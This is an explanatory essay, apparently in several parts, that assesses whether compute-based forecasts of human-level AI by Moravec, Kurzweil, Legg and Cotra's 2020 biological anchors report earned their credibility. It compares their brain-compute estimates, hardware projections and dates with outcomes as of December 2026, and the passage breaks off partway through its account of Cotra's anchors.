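# Did forecasts of AI based on computing power earn their credibility, or were they lucky?

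## What is a compute-anchored forecast, and what would vindicate one?

A compute-anchored forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach some milestone, usually human-level abilities, based on the price of computing power. The forecaster estimates how much computation the milestone needs and when somebody will be able to afford it. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making such estimates in the 1970s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, made well-known ones later, and Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote the best-known modern version in 2020. Their target is often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Forecasters define it differently, and judgments about who was right depend heavily on the definition used.

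### Compute and its price

"Compute" is the amount of calculation a computer performs or can perform. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in something like scientific notation. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The numbers are so large that people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

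Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) puts a V100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that cost about $10,000, at up to 10^14 FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar Fugaku supercomputer at about 4 × 10^17. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP, according to Scott Alexander's essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. At full speed, that training would have taken a single V100 about 32 years and Fugaku about three days.

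GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP is training compute, which a developer uses once to create a model. Runtime compute is what the model uses each time it runs. The early forecasts mostly concerned hardware that could run a mind. Carlsmith objects that training a system involves running it over and over (DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about five million games of Go), so training can take far more compute than running the finished system. Suppose a system uses 10^15 FLOP per second, and its training amounts to a billion seconds of running. Training then takes 10^24 FLOP, and a computer just fast enough to run the finished system would need three decades to train it.

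Computing gets cheaper fairly steadily. Moore's law, the best-known description of the trend, is the observation that the density of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. How much calculation a dollar buys is more useful to a forecaster. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, examined 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew tenfold in a little over eight. For the AI chips that companies bought from 2023 to 2025, it found a gain of about 49% a year after inflation, or a doubling every 1.7 years. The two studies measure performance differently, so the apparent speed-up is only suggestive. In the later period, performance per dollar hardly moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending.

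### Where the lines cross

The method is to estimate the compute required, project the compute available, and find the year when the available compute reaches the required amount.

Nobody can measure how much compute AGI needs before building it, so forecasters use a estimate from biology, usually of the human brain, called a biological anchor. Carlsmith's main calculation starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells. If each cell fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. Those two figures differ by a factor of a million, and both assume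 the right software, which may be very hard to write.

A forecaster who projects available compute has to decide whose computer counts. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange over Moravec's forecasts, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether the pace of progress is set by the median researcher's machine or by the largest machine that any AI researcher can use. The supercomputer Fugaku is about 4,000 times as fast as a V100 GPU, so if available compute doubles every year, choosing one over the other shifts the forecast by about twelve years.

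"Effective compute" grows as chips get cheaper, budgets rise, and researchers find methods that reach the same result with less compute (algorithmic progress). These gains multiply, so if a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, budgets double, and better methods halve the compute needed, effective compute grows sixfold a year (1.5 × 2 × 2).

With a requirement, a starting point and a growth rate in hand, the rest is one line:

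**years to wait = log(required compute / available compute) / log(yearly growth factor)**

A millionfold gap closes in 6 years at tenfold growth a year, since log(1,000,000) is 6 and log(10) is 1. At twofold growth a year, it takes about 20 years, because log(2) is 0.301. The table compares these two cases with what falling prices alone would deliver, at Epoch AI's measured rates and at the pace of Moore's law.

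| Source of growth | Yearly factor | Years to gain a factor of ten | Years to close a gap of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU prices, 2006–2021 | 1.33 | 8.2 | 49 |
| Moore's law | 1.41 | 6.6 | 40 |
| AI chip prices, 2023–2025 | 1.49 | 5.8 | 35 |
| Toy case, twofold | 2 | 3.3 | 20 |
| Toy case, tenfold | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Because the method uses logarithms, some mistakes affect the predicted date less than others. A forecaster who is wrong about the brain's computing power by a factor of a thousand misses the date by three years if compute grows tenfold a year, and by ten years if it only doubles each year. A mistake about the growth rate lengthens or shortens the entire wait proportionally.

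The formula gives the year in which enough compute becomes affordable. Treating that as the year AGI arrives requires the further assumption that computing power is the bottleneck, which Karnofsky made explicit when explaining Cotra's version in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Training a model also takes researchers, experiments and a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task, and Karnofsky acknowledged that arranging those tries might be prohibitively difficult.

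### Four claims that praise runs together

Saying that a compute-based forecaster "was right" can mean that the hardware projection was right, that compute turned out to be what mattered, that the date was right, or that the date was right for the reasons given. Each claim needs different evidence, and a forecaster could be lucky in a different way on each.

The hardware assumption is the easiest to check, because chips have published speeds and prices. Cotra assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years, and Epoch AI's figure for GPUs is very close, at 2.46 years. But Epoch AI's data stop in 2021, a year after Cotra wrote, so they mostly confirm that Cotra read the existing trend correctly. The chips of 2023 to 2025 are a better test of the projection, and they improved somewhat faster. A forecast with the wrong growth rate could still match the true figure by luck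 in the year when somebody checks. Anyone checking in mid-2024 would have found near-stagnation, and anyone checking eighteen months later would have found a boom. A wrong rate is unlikely to keep matching yearly figures over a decade or two.

A forecast can project hardware progress well and still get the date of AI badly wrong. In the book chapter *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rated the brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, converted this to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and found that this much computing already cost only about $3 an hour. If Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered a lot more than software, the robot revolution should already have started, but it had not. Either the brain's computing power is greater than Moravec estimated, or cheap hardware was not sufficient, and we cannot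 determine which from price data.

The next claim is that compute is what mattered. Moravec held that growth in computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were already sufficient and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec's later account, recounts McCarthy joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Experiments would support Moravec if they showed that the same method gives steadily better results with more compute, and that today's best ideas achieve little on old machines. They would support McCarthy if somebody got modern abilities out of a computer from the 1970s. But compute has grown almost every year, and so have the money, the data and the number of people in the field, so a forecaster who picked compute could look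 right merely because it rose alongside the real cause of progress.

A forecast's date can be tested against only one event, which is weak evidence about the method behind it. If a hundred people each name a different year in the century, one of them will be right whatever they based it on. To tell whether a correct date was lucky, we can look at everyone who used the method, including those who missed, and at whether the forecaster held to one date or gave several. Some defenders claim less for the method. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, treats it as a way of setting limits on when AI might arrive. An early arrival would be much stronger evidence against a point forecast than against a claim of the form "probably by 2100".

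The most demanding claim is that a forecast was right for the right reasons, and testing it requires checking the inputs, because errors can cancel. If a forecaster assumes a millionfold gap in compute and tenfold annual growth, the predicted wait is six years. If the true gap is a thousandfold and true growth is about 3.2-fold, the wait is still six years. The date would be right even though both inputs were badly wrong, and the forecaster could not expect to repeat the success. A forecast passes this test if the compute requirement, prices, budgets and algorithmic progress each turned out roughly as stated, and the milestone arrived when compute reached the stated level. A forecast can also have sound inputs and still get the date wrong. Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra's premises mostly held up but her date was some twenty years too late, and leaves open whether averaging several doubtful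 anchors was sound design or "just good luck".

### What AI can do in December 2026

We need a fixed reference point to judge whether forecasts got their dates right. At the end of 2026, AI is better than nearly all people at mathematics, can complete software tasks that would take a skilled person days, and is still worse than people at work that requires judgment.

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. That month, OpenAI proposed a solution, found by an internal model, to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which has carried a million-dollar Millennium Prize since 2000. OpenAI reports that its public model GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified the proof, though Todd notes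 that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a system into unfamiliar puzzle worlds without instructions, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

The standard measure for longer work is the task time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long a human expert takes to do each task, then fits a curve relating a model's success to that time. The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds at a given rate, generally 50% or 80%. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth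 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Those are mostly tasks that a computer can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, and that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

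The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their in-house use. The extrapolation gave the best models of September a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while Naam's ratios put the in-house horizons at about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with a definite answer and that real work is messier. Even so, AI is already speeding up research on AI. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

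There is no agreement on whether all this amounts to AGI. After Astra's release, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, both said that AGI had come, but the AGI Society pointed out that neither gave a definition and that no generally accepted test exists. For *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser asked researchers who had used the term since before the companies adopted it, and found that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. The forecasting panel LEAP uses a stricter standard, which requires AI to outdo top-decile experts at 90% of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Its median date in the spring of 2026 was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. That survey predates the autumn's results, and Todd's scoring shows that panel members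 had mostly expected slower progress than occurred, so that date may well change.

A forecaster who promised human-level AI by 2010 was wrong under every one of these definitions. It is too early to judge one who said 2028, and the criticism that Cotra's forecast is "twenty years too late" compares a date in the 2050s with the dates people currently expect.

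## What did Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg predict, and how did their dates move?

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each ended up expecting human-level AI between the mid-2020s and 2040. Moravec had first predicted the late 1980s, then about 2000. The hardware projections he made from 1988 onwards came true early, while Kurzweil's best-known hardware projection is running about ten years late. Legg has kept nearly the same date since about 2000, but by 2009 he no longer thought computing power was the main obstacle.

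### Moravec: from 1988 to 2040

In the 1970s Moravec was building a robot at Stanford that steered by television camera. The computer, a PDP-10, ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS) and needed several minutes to process each frame. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated in two ways how far it fell short of a brain.

Moravec based one estimate on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he treated each glimpse as a picture of a million points, and the eye takes in about ten pictures a second. He guessed that the visual cortex is thick enough to apply a thousand simple operations, such as edge detection, to each picture. That makes 10,000 whole-picture operations a second. The PDP-10 needed at least 160 seconds for one, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a programmable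 computer can skip the parts of a picture that don't matter.

The other estimate covered the whole brain. Moravec defined the computing power of a machine that can move to any of N equally likely states in t seconds as log₂(N)/t, in bits per second. He assumed 40 billion neurons, each either firing or not, and each able to change every thousandth of a second. This gives 40 billion bits per millisecond, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second. The PDP-10's power was about 8.5 × 10^6 bits per second, so the brain was nearly five million times as powerful, which Moravec rounded to a million. He let neurons switch a thousand times a second, whereas Carlsmith assumes they fire at most once a second on average. That raises Moravec's estimate, but he also ignored the thousands of connections each neuron has, which lowers it.

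The cost of an electronic switch had fallen tenfold every five years, and Moravec expected the new microprocessors to bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years and a tenfold fall in the five after that. He estimated that $1,000 bought a machine slightly weaker than a PDP-10 in 1978, and that $1 million would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s ten years later, "putting human equivalence within reach". He thought raw power would make up for clumsy programs, as a strong enough engine gets a badly shaped aircraft off the ground.

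The hardware forecast failed along with the AI forecast. It implied that a PDP-10's worth of computing would cost about a dollar by 1988. According to Moravec's account in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, a workstation with that much computing power still cost tens of thousands of dollars in the mid-1980s. Some of that money paid for a screen, a disk and more memory, but the forecast was off by a factor of roughly 10,000.

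Moravec's later accounts make his early forecast sound more conditional than it was. In them, he wrote that a crash programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, costing billions of dollars, might have produced 10^12 operations per second within ten years. A million machines would have cost a billion dollars at 1978 prices, but in the 1978 essay he also expected the price to fall to a million dollars within the decade, which would have made such a programme unnecessary.

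By the end of the 1970s nobody had started such a programme, and Moravec moved the date to about twenty years away, assuming a supercomputer of the kind that weapons laboratories bought. By the mid-1980s he doubted that AI researchers would get even a supercomputer. Computing was getting cheaper, but their machines had been stuck at about 1 MIPS for decades, because laboratories kept replacing shared mainframes with smaller computers for each group and then for each person. So for his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated when a personal computer would match the brain's computing power. Much of the delay in his forecast came from this change in his assumption about who would buy the computer.

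He also replaced his estimate of the brain's computing power. The retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and motion, and robot vision programs do similar work. The retina processes about a million regions ten times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 operations per second. In 1988 Moravec scaled this figure by the number of neurons and got 10^13 for the whole brain. In the late 1990s he scaled it by volume instead, on the grounds that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The retina's processing layer weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, or 75,000 times as much, which gives roughly 10^14. This method assumes that every gram of brain computes as intensively as the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) called it a "risky extrapolation" that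 would have to serve until something better came along.

The dates Moravec attached to 10^14 vary from text to text. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) predicted that a $1,000 computer would have humanlike competence in forty years, or about 2038. In a magazine article of December 1999, he expected a freely moving machine with human intellect by 2040. The article's subtitle gives 2050, but in the text he predicted that robots would surpass people "well before 2050". A year later he wrote that two or three more decades would close the gap, and in 2004 he recalled that his prediction had been about 2030.

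Most of this spread comes from the growth rate. The remaining gap was a factor of a million, or twenty doublings. According to Moravec's figures, computing per dollar had doubled every year in the 1990s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every two years before that. At those rates, twenty doublings would take 20, 30 and 40 years respectively. The 1999 article describes its wait of 30 or 40 years as "at the present pace", but that wait matches the slower rates of the 1980s and earlier.

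Moravec also forecast progress in robots, his own field. He expected a new generation each decade, starting with lizardlike machines running at 5,000 MIPS by about 2010, followed by mouselike ones at 100,000, monkeylike ones at 5 million and humanlike ones at 100 million. The first generation was supposed to do almost any simple household chore. By 2010 computers of that speed were cheap, but no such robot was on sale. He had been wrong about household robots before, admitting in 1998 that they were the big exception to the good record of his 1988 book.

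### Did the 1988 book promise AI by 2010?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher and a critic of compute-based forecasts, reads Moravec's *Mind Children* as predicting strong AI around 2010. If this reading is correct, Moravec's method had publicly failed long before anyone credited him with foresight. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, the essayist Gwern Branwen and others replied that Yudkowsky had misread the book.

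The disputed passage is about hardware. Moravec projected that, at the past rate of improvement, supercomputers costing $10 million would match the brain's 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that personal computers costing $1,000 would do so by 2030. These are the same forecast at two prices, since a ten-thousandfold fall in price over about twenty years is tenfold every five years, the rate Moravec had measured in the 1970s.

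The book's forecast for AI itself is in a section titled "Human equivalence in 40 years", meaning 2028. The book also describes robots that would surpass people in reasoning and work alongside them in half a century. Moravec confirmed this reading in the 1998 preface, where he wrote that the book had "rescheduled" humanlike performance for personal computers in forty years. (He gave their price as $10,000, not $1,000.) So the defenders are right that the book gave 2010 as the date for an expensive machine and about 2028 for AI.

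Yudkowsky would have had a stronger case against Moravec's earlier forecasts, which predicted human equivalence by about 1988 and then by about 2000. Both dates passed without it.

It is also fair to ask why a $10 million computer would not have been enough. Machines reached 10^13 operations per second before 2008, the year Yudkowsky gives. Several supercomputers had passed that speed by the early 2000s, according to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and by 2004 Virginia Tech had done it for about $6 million by wiring together 1,100 Macintosh computers. The hardware therefore arrived earlier and cost less than projected. Moravec pointed out that nobody was using such machines for robotics, and some of his defenders add that he saw cheap compute as the point where serious research could start. That reading is reasonable, but it makes the forecast hard to test because he never said how long the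 research would take.

### Kurzweil: hardware in 2023, AI in 2029

Kurzweil has changed his dates much less. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent remarks, he says that in 1999 he used data on the price of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029. Several hundred AI experts then met at Stanford to discuss the prediction, and about 80% agreed that such AI would come but expected it to take a century.

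The calculation is set out most fully by Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. This is 200 times Moravec's highest figure. Supercomputers would reach it by 2010, and $1,000 would buy it around 2023. (Elsewhere in the same essay he has personal computers getting there around 2020.)

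For prices, Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2000, so he concluded that the growth rate was itself growing. The curve he fitted simplifies to:

**calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)**

This gives about 2.5 × 10^9 for 2000 and about 10^16 for 2023. The annual growth factor it implies rises from 1.8 in 2000 to 2.1 in 2023. Kurzweil attributed this acceleration to a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers design the next ones while spending on computing also grows.

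*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, halves his brain estimate to 10^16 calculations per second and keeps the date of 2023. That is reasonable, since halving the requirement moves the date by less than a year on such a steep curve. Kurzweil also estimated that simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take 10^19, which the curve reaches only eight or nine years later. He therefore argued that even large errors about the brain hardly matter, but at the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, a thousandfold error shifts the date by 17 years.

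The step from hardware in 2023 to AI in 2029 is less exact. Kurzweil wrote that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and he expected most of the software to come from scanning and copying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his argument: the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, databases of scans were growing about as fast, and understanding would follow. AI Impacts objects that this shows at most that software would develop quickly, since Kurzweil never converted this progress into years or compared it with progress in hardware.

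AI developers built language models without copying the brain, by training them mainly on text, a route Kurzweil had also mentioned. In 2001 he expected that computers would read and understand documents on their own in the 2010s, and that people would then have them read all the world's literature. That fairly describes what developers were attempting by the time of GPT-3 in 2020.

Kurzweil's target for 2029 has two versions. In the 2005 book, a computer passes the Turing test, meaning that its intelligence is indistinguishable from a human's. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also repeatedly said that an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". The second version is much more demanding, so he could easily turn out to be right about only one of them.

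### Legg: one date, different reasons

Legg published his forecast in yearly blog posts. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) wrote that for the past ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. This time he gave a distribution in which 2025 was still the most likely year, but the probability he gave to the 2030s raised the mean to 2028. He was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036.

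At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. A log-normal curve with that peak and mean has its midpoint at about 2027, so roughly half of his probability falls before December 2026.

In his 2009 post, Legg projected that the fastest supercomputer would reach 10^18 FLOP per second by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030, but he did not estimate the brain's computing power. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold AGI back. He thought the main question was whether anybody could find the right algorithms, and that more compute would help with that because researchers could search more widely and use less efficient methods.

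The rest of his case came from neuroscience. Legg thought that researchers already had a good idea of how the brain learns from reward, and that the cortex was the hard part. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models that could fill the cortex's role, and listed deep belief networks and several other methods of the time as candidates. Powerful generative models did arrive within the decade, but they came from the transformer, a design Google researchers published in 2017, not from any method on his list.

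In the comments below the post, the researcher Carl Shulman objected to the 90% range, arguing that other people with similar knowledge disagreed with Legg, so Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing had similar estimates, but conceded that there was probably a selection bias in whom he had asked. In a 2011 interview he gave a much wider range, with a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. The middle of the forecast had hardly moved, but he now allowed a 10% chance that AGI would come after 2050, while his 2009 range had left only about 5% for any date after 2036.

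Legg gave a different account of his reasoning on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023. He said he had concluded around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, that computing power and data would both grow exponentially for decades. That would make algorithms that can exploit them more and more valuable, so people would probably find such algorithms. In the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he expected that to start unlocking AGI. This account describes what happened better than the 2009 post, which does not mention the growth of data. Legg may well have believed it all along, but he gave this account after the fact.

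If Legg got his date partly by reading Kurzweil, then Legg's 2028 and Kurzweil's 2029 are not independent forecasts, which matters when counting successes.

More recently, Legg has distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that most people can typically do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave the minimal version a 50% chance by 2028 and expected the full version three to six years later. In his 2009 post, Legg didn't specify which of the two he meant by "roughly human level". If he meant the full version, his date has moved to the early 2030s.

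### The slowdown after 2009

All three men expected computing to keep improving at something like its historical pace, and supercomputers stayed fairly close to their projections. In the late 1970s, Moravec predicted 10^12 operations per second in about twenty years, and ASCI Red, a machine at Sandia National Laboratories, reached that speed in 1997. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates were each about two years early. Kurzweil predicted 2 × 10^16 by 2010, and IBM's Sequoia reached that peak speed in 2012. Legg predicted 10^18 by 2020. Fugaku had about 4 × 10^17 that year, and Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed 10^18 in 2022.

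Since then the fastest machines have improved slowly on LINPACK, the benchmark Legg used. El Capitan, which held the record at the end of 2025, was only about 1.6 times as fast as Frontier. To reach 10^20 before 2030, supercomputers would need to become more than 50 times faster within about four years.

Cheap computers compared very well with the forecasts until about 2009, because of graphics cards. Legg's post mentions a PC with two high-end graphics cards that ran at about 10^13 FLOP per second, a speed Moravec had expected in a personal computer between 2020 and 2030. If the PC cost around $2,500, it also provided three or four times as much computing per dollar as Kurzweil's curve required. Kurzweil had assumed that hardware suited to neural networks would be at least 100 times cheaper to run than ordinary processors, but he had in mind special, partly analog circuits. Legg cites a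 paper in which graphics cards trained neural networks about 100 times faster than ordinary processors, so Kurzweil got roughly the advantage he expected from chips made for video games.

That gain came only once. In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil says current hardware performs half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, 85 years after his starting point of 1939. So $1,000 bought about 5 × 10^14 calculations per second in 2024. This beats Moravec's last target, 10^14 for $1,000, at least six years early. But it is only one-fortieth of Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 and one-twentieth of his lower estimate. His curve rises about 20,000-fold from 2009 to 2024, whereas these figures show little more than a 100-fold gain, or a doubling roughly every two years. At the rates Epoch AI measured, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 between about 2033 and 2037.

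Kurzweil foresaw part of the problem. He wrote in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019, when chip features would be only a few atoms wide. But he wrongly assumed that a new technology, such as three-dimensional chips or carbon nanotubes, would take over and improve even faster. Legg was more careful, and wrote in 2009 that growth was unlikely to keep accelerating for much longer. Moravec's later targets stayed achievable despite the slowdown mainly because they were low. If he had used Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, his $1,000 computer would be late too.

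### The forecasts and their outcomes

| Forecaster and year | Compute figure (operations per second) | Hardware date | AI date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | About 10^12 (a million PDP-10s) | $1 million machine by 1988 | About 1988 | Both wrong; price off by about 10,000 times |
| Moravec, late 1970s | About 10^12 | Supercomputer by about 2000 | About 2000 | Hardware right (1997); AI wrong |
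| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010; personal computer by 2030 | About 2028 | Both hardware targets met early; AI date still open |
| Moravec, 1998–2000 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer between 2020 and 2038 | About 2040 | Hardware met by 2024; household robots missed their 2010 date; AI date still open |
| Kurzweil, 1999–2005 | 2 × 10^16, later 10^16 | Supercomputer by 2010; $1,000 computer by 2023 | 2029 | Supercomputer two years late; $1,000 computer 20 to 40 times too slow in 2024; AI date still open |
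| Legg, 2009 | No brain estimate | Fastest machine at 10^18 by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030 | Most likely 2025, mean 2028, 90% range 2018–2036 | 10^18 two years late; 10^20 far off on LINPACK; about half the probability used up |
| Legg, later interview | None given | None given | 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028; full AGI three to six years later | Still open |

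## How did the 2020 biological anchors report turn compute into dates?

Ajeya Cotra tried to predict when computers could train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had mostly tried to predict when computers could run one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods. She then projected how fast better methods would reduce that amount, and how fast cheaper chips and bigger budgets would increase the amount a developer could afford. From these projections, she calculated the probability, for each year, that developers could afford enough compute.

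Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra took this to mean economic growth speeding up tenfold, from about 3% a year to about 30%. She thought a single model could cause this by taking over a large share of jobs, or by doing the hardest parts of science and engineering with little human help.

Cotra released the report as a draft in September 2020 and described its estimates as "very much in flux" in the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*. Epoch AI's guide, *Grokking Bioanchors*, says the report probably had a major influence on AI safety researchers, although few people are likely to have read all of its 200-odd pages.

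### From a brain to a training run

Cotra took 10^15 FLOP/s as her central estimate for the human brain and raised it to 10^16 for a transformative model. One reason for a large increase was that human-made devices generally use ten to a thousand times as much energy as their natural counterparts. But a model wouldn't need every skill that evolution gave people, so she settled on a factor of ten.

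Cotra next estimated the model's size in parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Neural networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and she assumed that a model working at human speed would run anywhere from once every ten seconds to ten times a second. She chose about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain.

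Training compute then follows from a short formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^0.8**

F is the compute the model uses per second at human speed, P is its number of parameters, and K × P^0.8 is the number of examples it must learn from. K is a constant, about 1,700 in Cotra's worked example. She based the exponent of 0.8 mainly on experiments with language models. With that exponent, a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

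H is the "horizon length", the time a model has to act before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A language model that predicts the next word finds out almost immediately whether it was right, so its horizon is about a second. If a model spends two years on a proof and only then hears whether the proof works, its horizon is two years. (It is unrelated to METR's task time horizon.)

Cotra's example is a model that learns to play unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. A person needs a few hours to get good at a new game, so she assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds. For a network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s, the formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar, training would cost $200 million. With feedback every second, training the same network would cost less than $60,000.

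She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She argued that it could be long because a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals that took months or years to grow up and breed, so comparing two models' ability to learn might take just as long. But she also listed ways around the problem. Developers can reward actions that usually lead to good results later, much as parents praise children for doing homework. They can also break long reasoning into short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones.

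The estimate of training compute is very sensitive to these assumptions. Suppose training covers tasks from one second to 32 years long, in tiers that are each ten times longer than the last. If 80% of the data goes to the shortest tier, 80% of the remainder to the next, and so on, Cotra's calculation gives an average horizon of 15 minutes. If the share is 20%, the average is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much compute.

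### The six anchors

Cotra counted six anchors because she treated short, medium and long horizons as three separate hypotheses. Hadshar groups these three together in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and counts four, while Astral Codex Ten counts five.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 5% |
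| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% | 25% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% | 35% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 65% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% | 80% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | – | 10% | 100% |

The three **neural network** anchors use the brain-sized model described above. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium horizons from 17 minutes to about twelve days, and long horizons from twelve days to 32 years. Their geometric midpoints are 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. Putting nine hours into the formula gives 2 × 10^35 FLOP, about seven times the median in the table. Cotra combined whole probability distributions, so multiplying the central values reproduces her medians only roughly.

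She regarded the long horizon as a cautious default and thought there was an 80% chance that it, or something requiring less compute, would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to reduce the horizon by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

For the **lifetime** anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. She raised the figure a thousandfold, partly because AI learns much more slowly than people. AlphaStar, for example, had practised for the equivalent of 10,000 human lifetimes.

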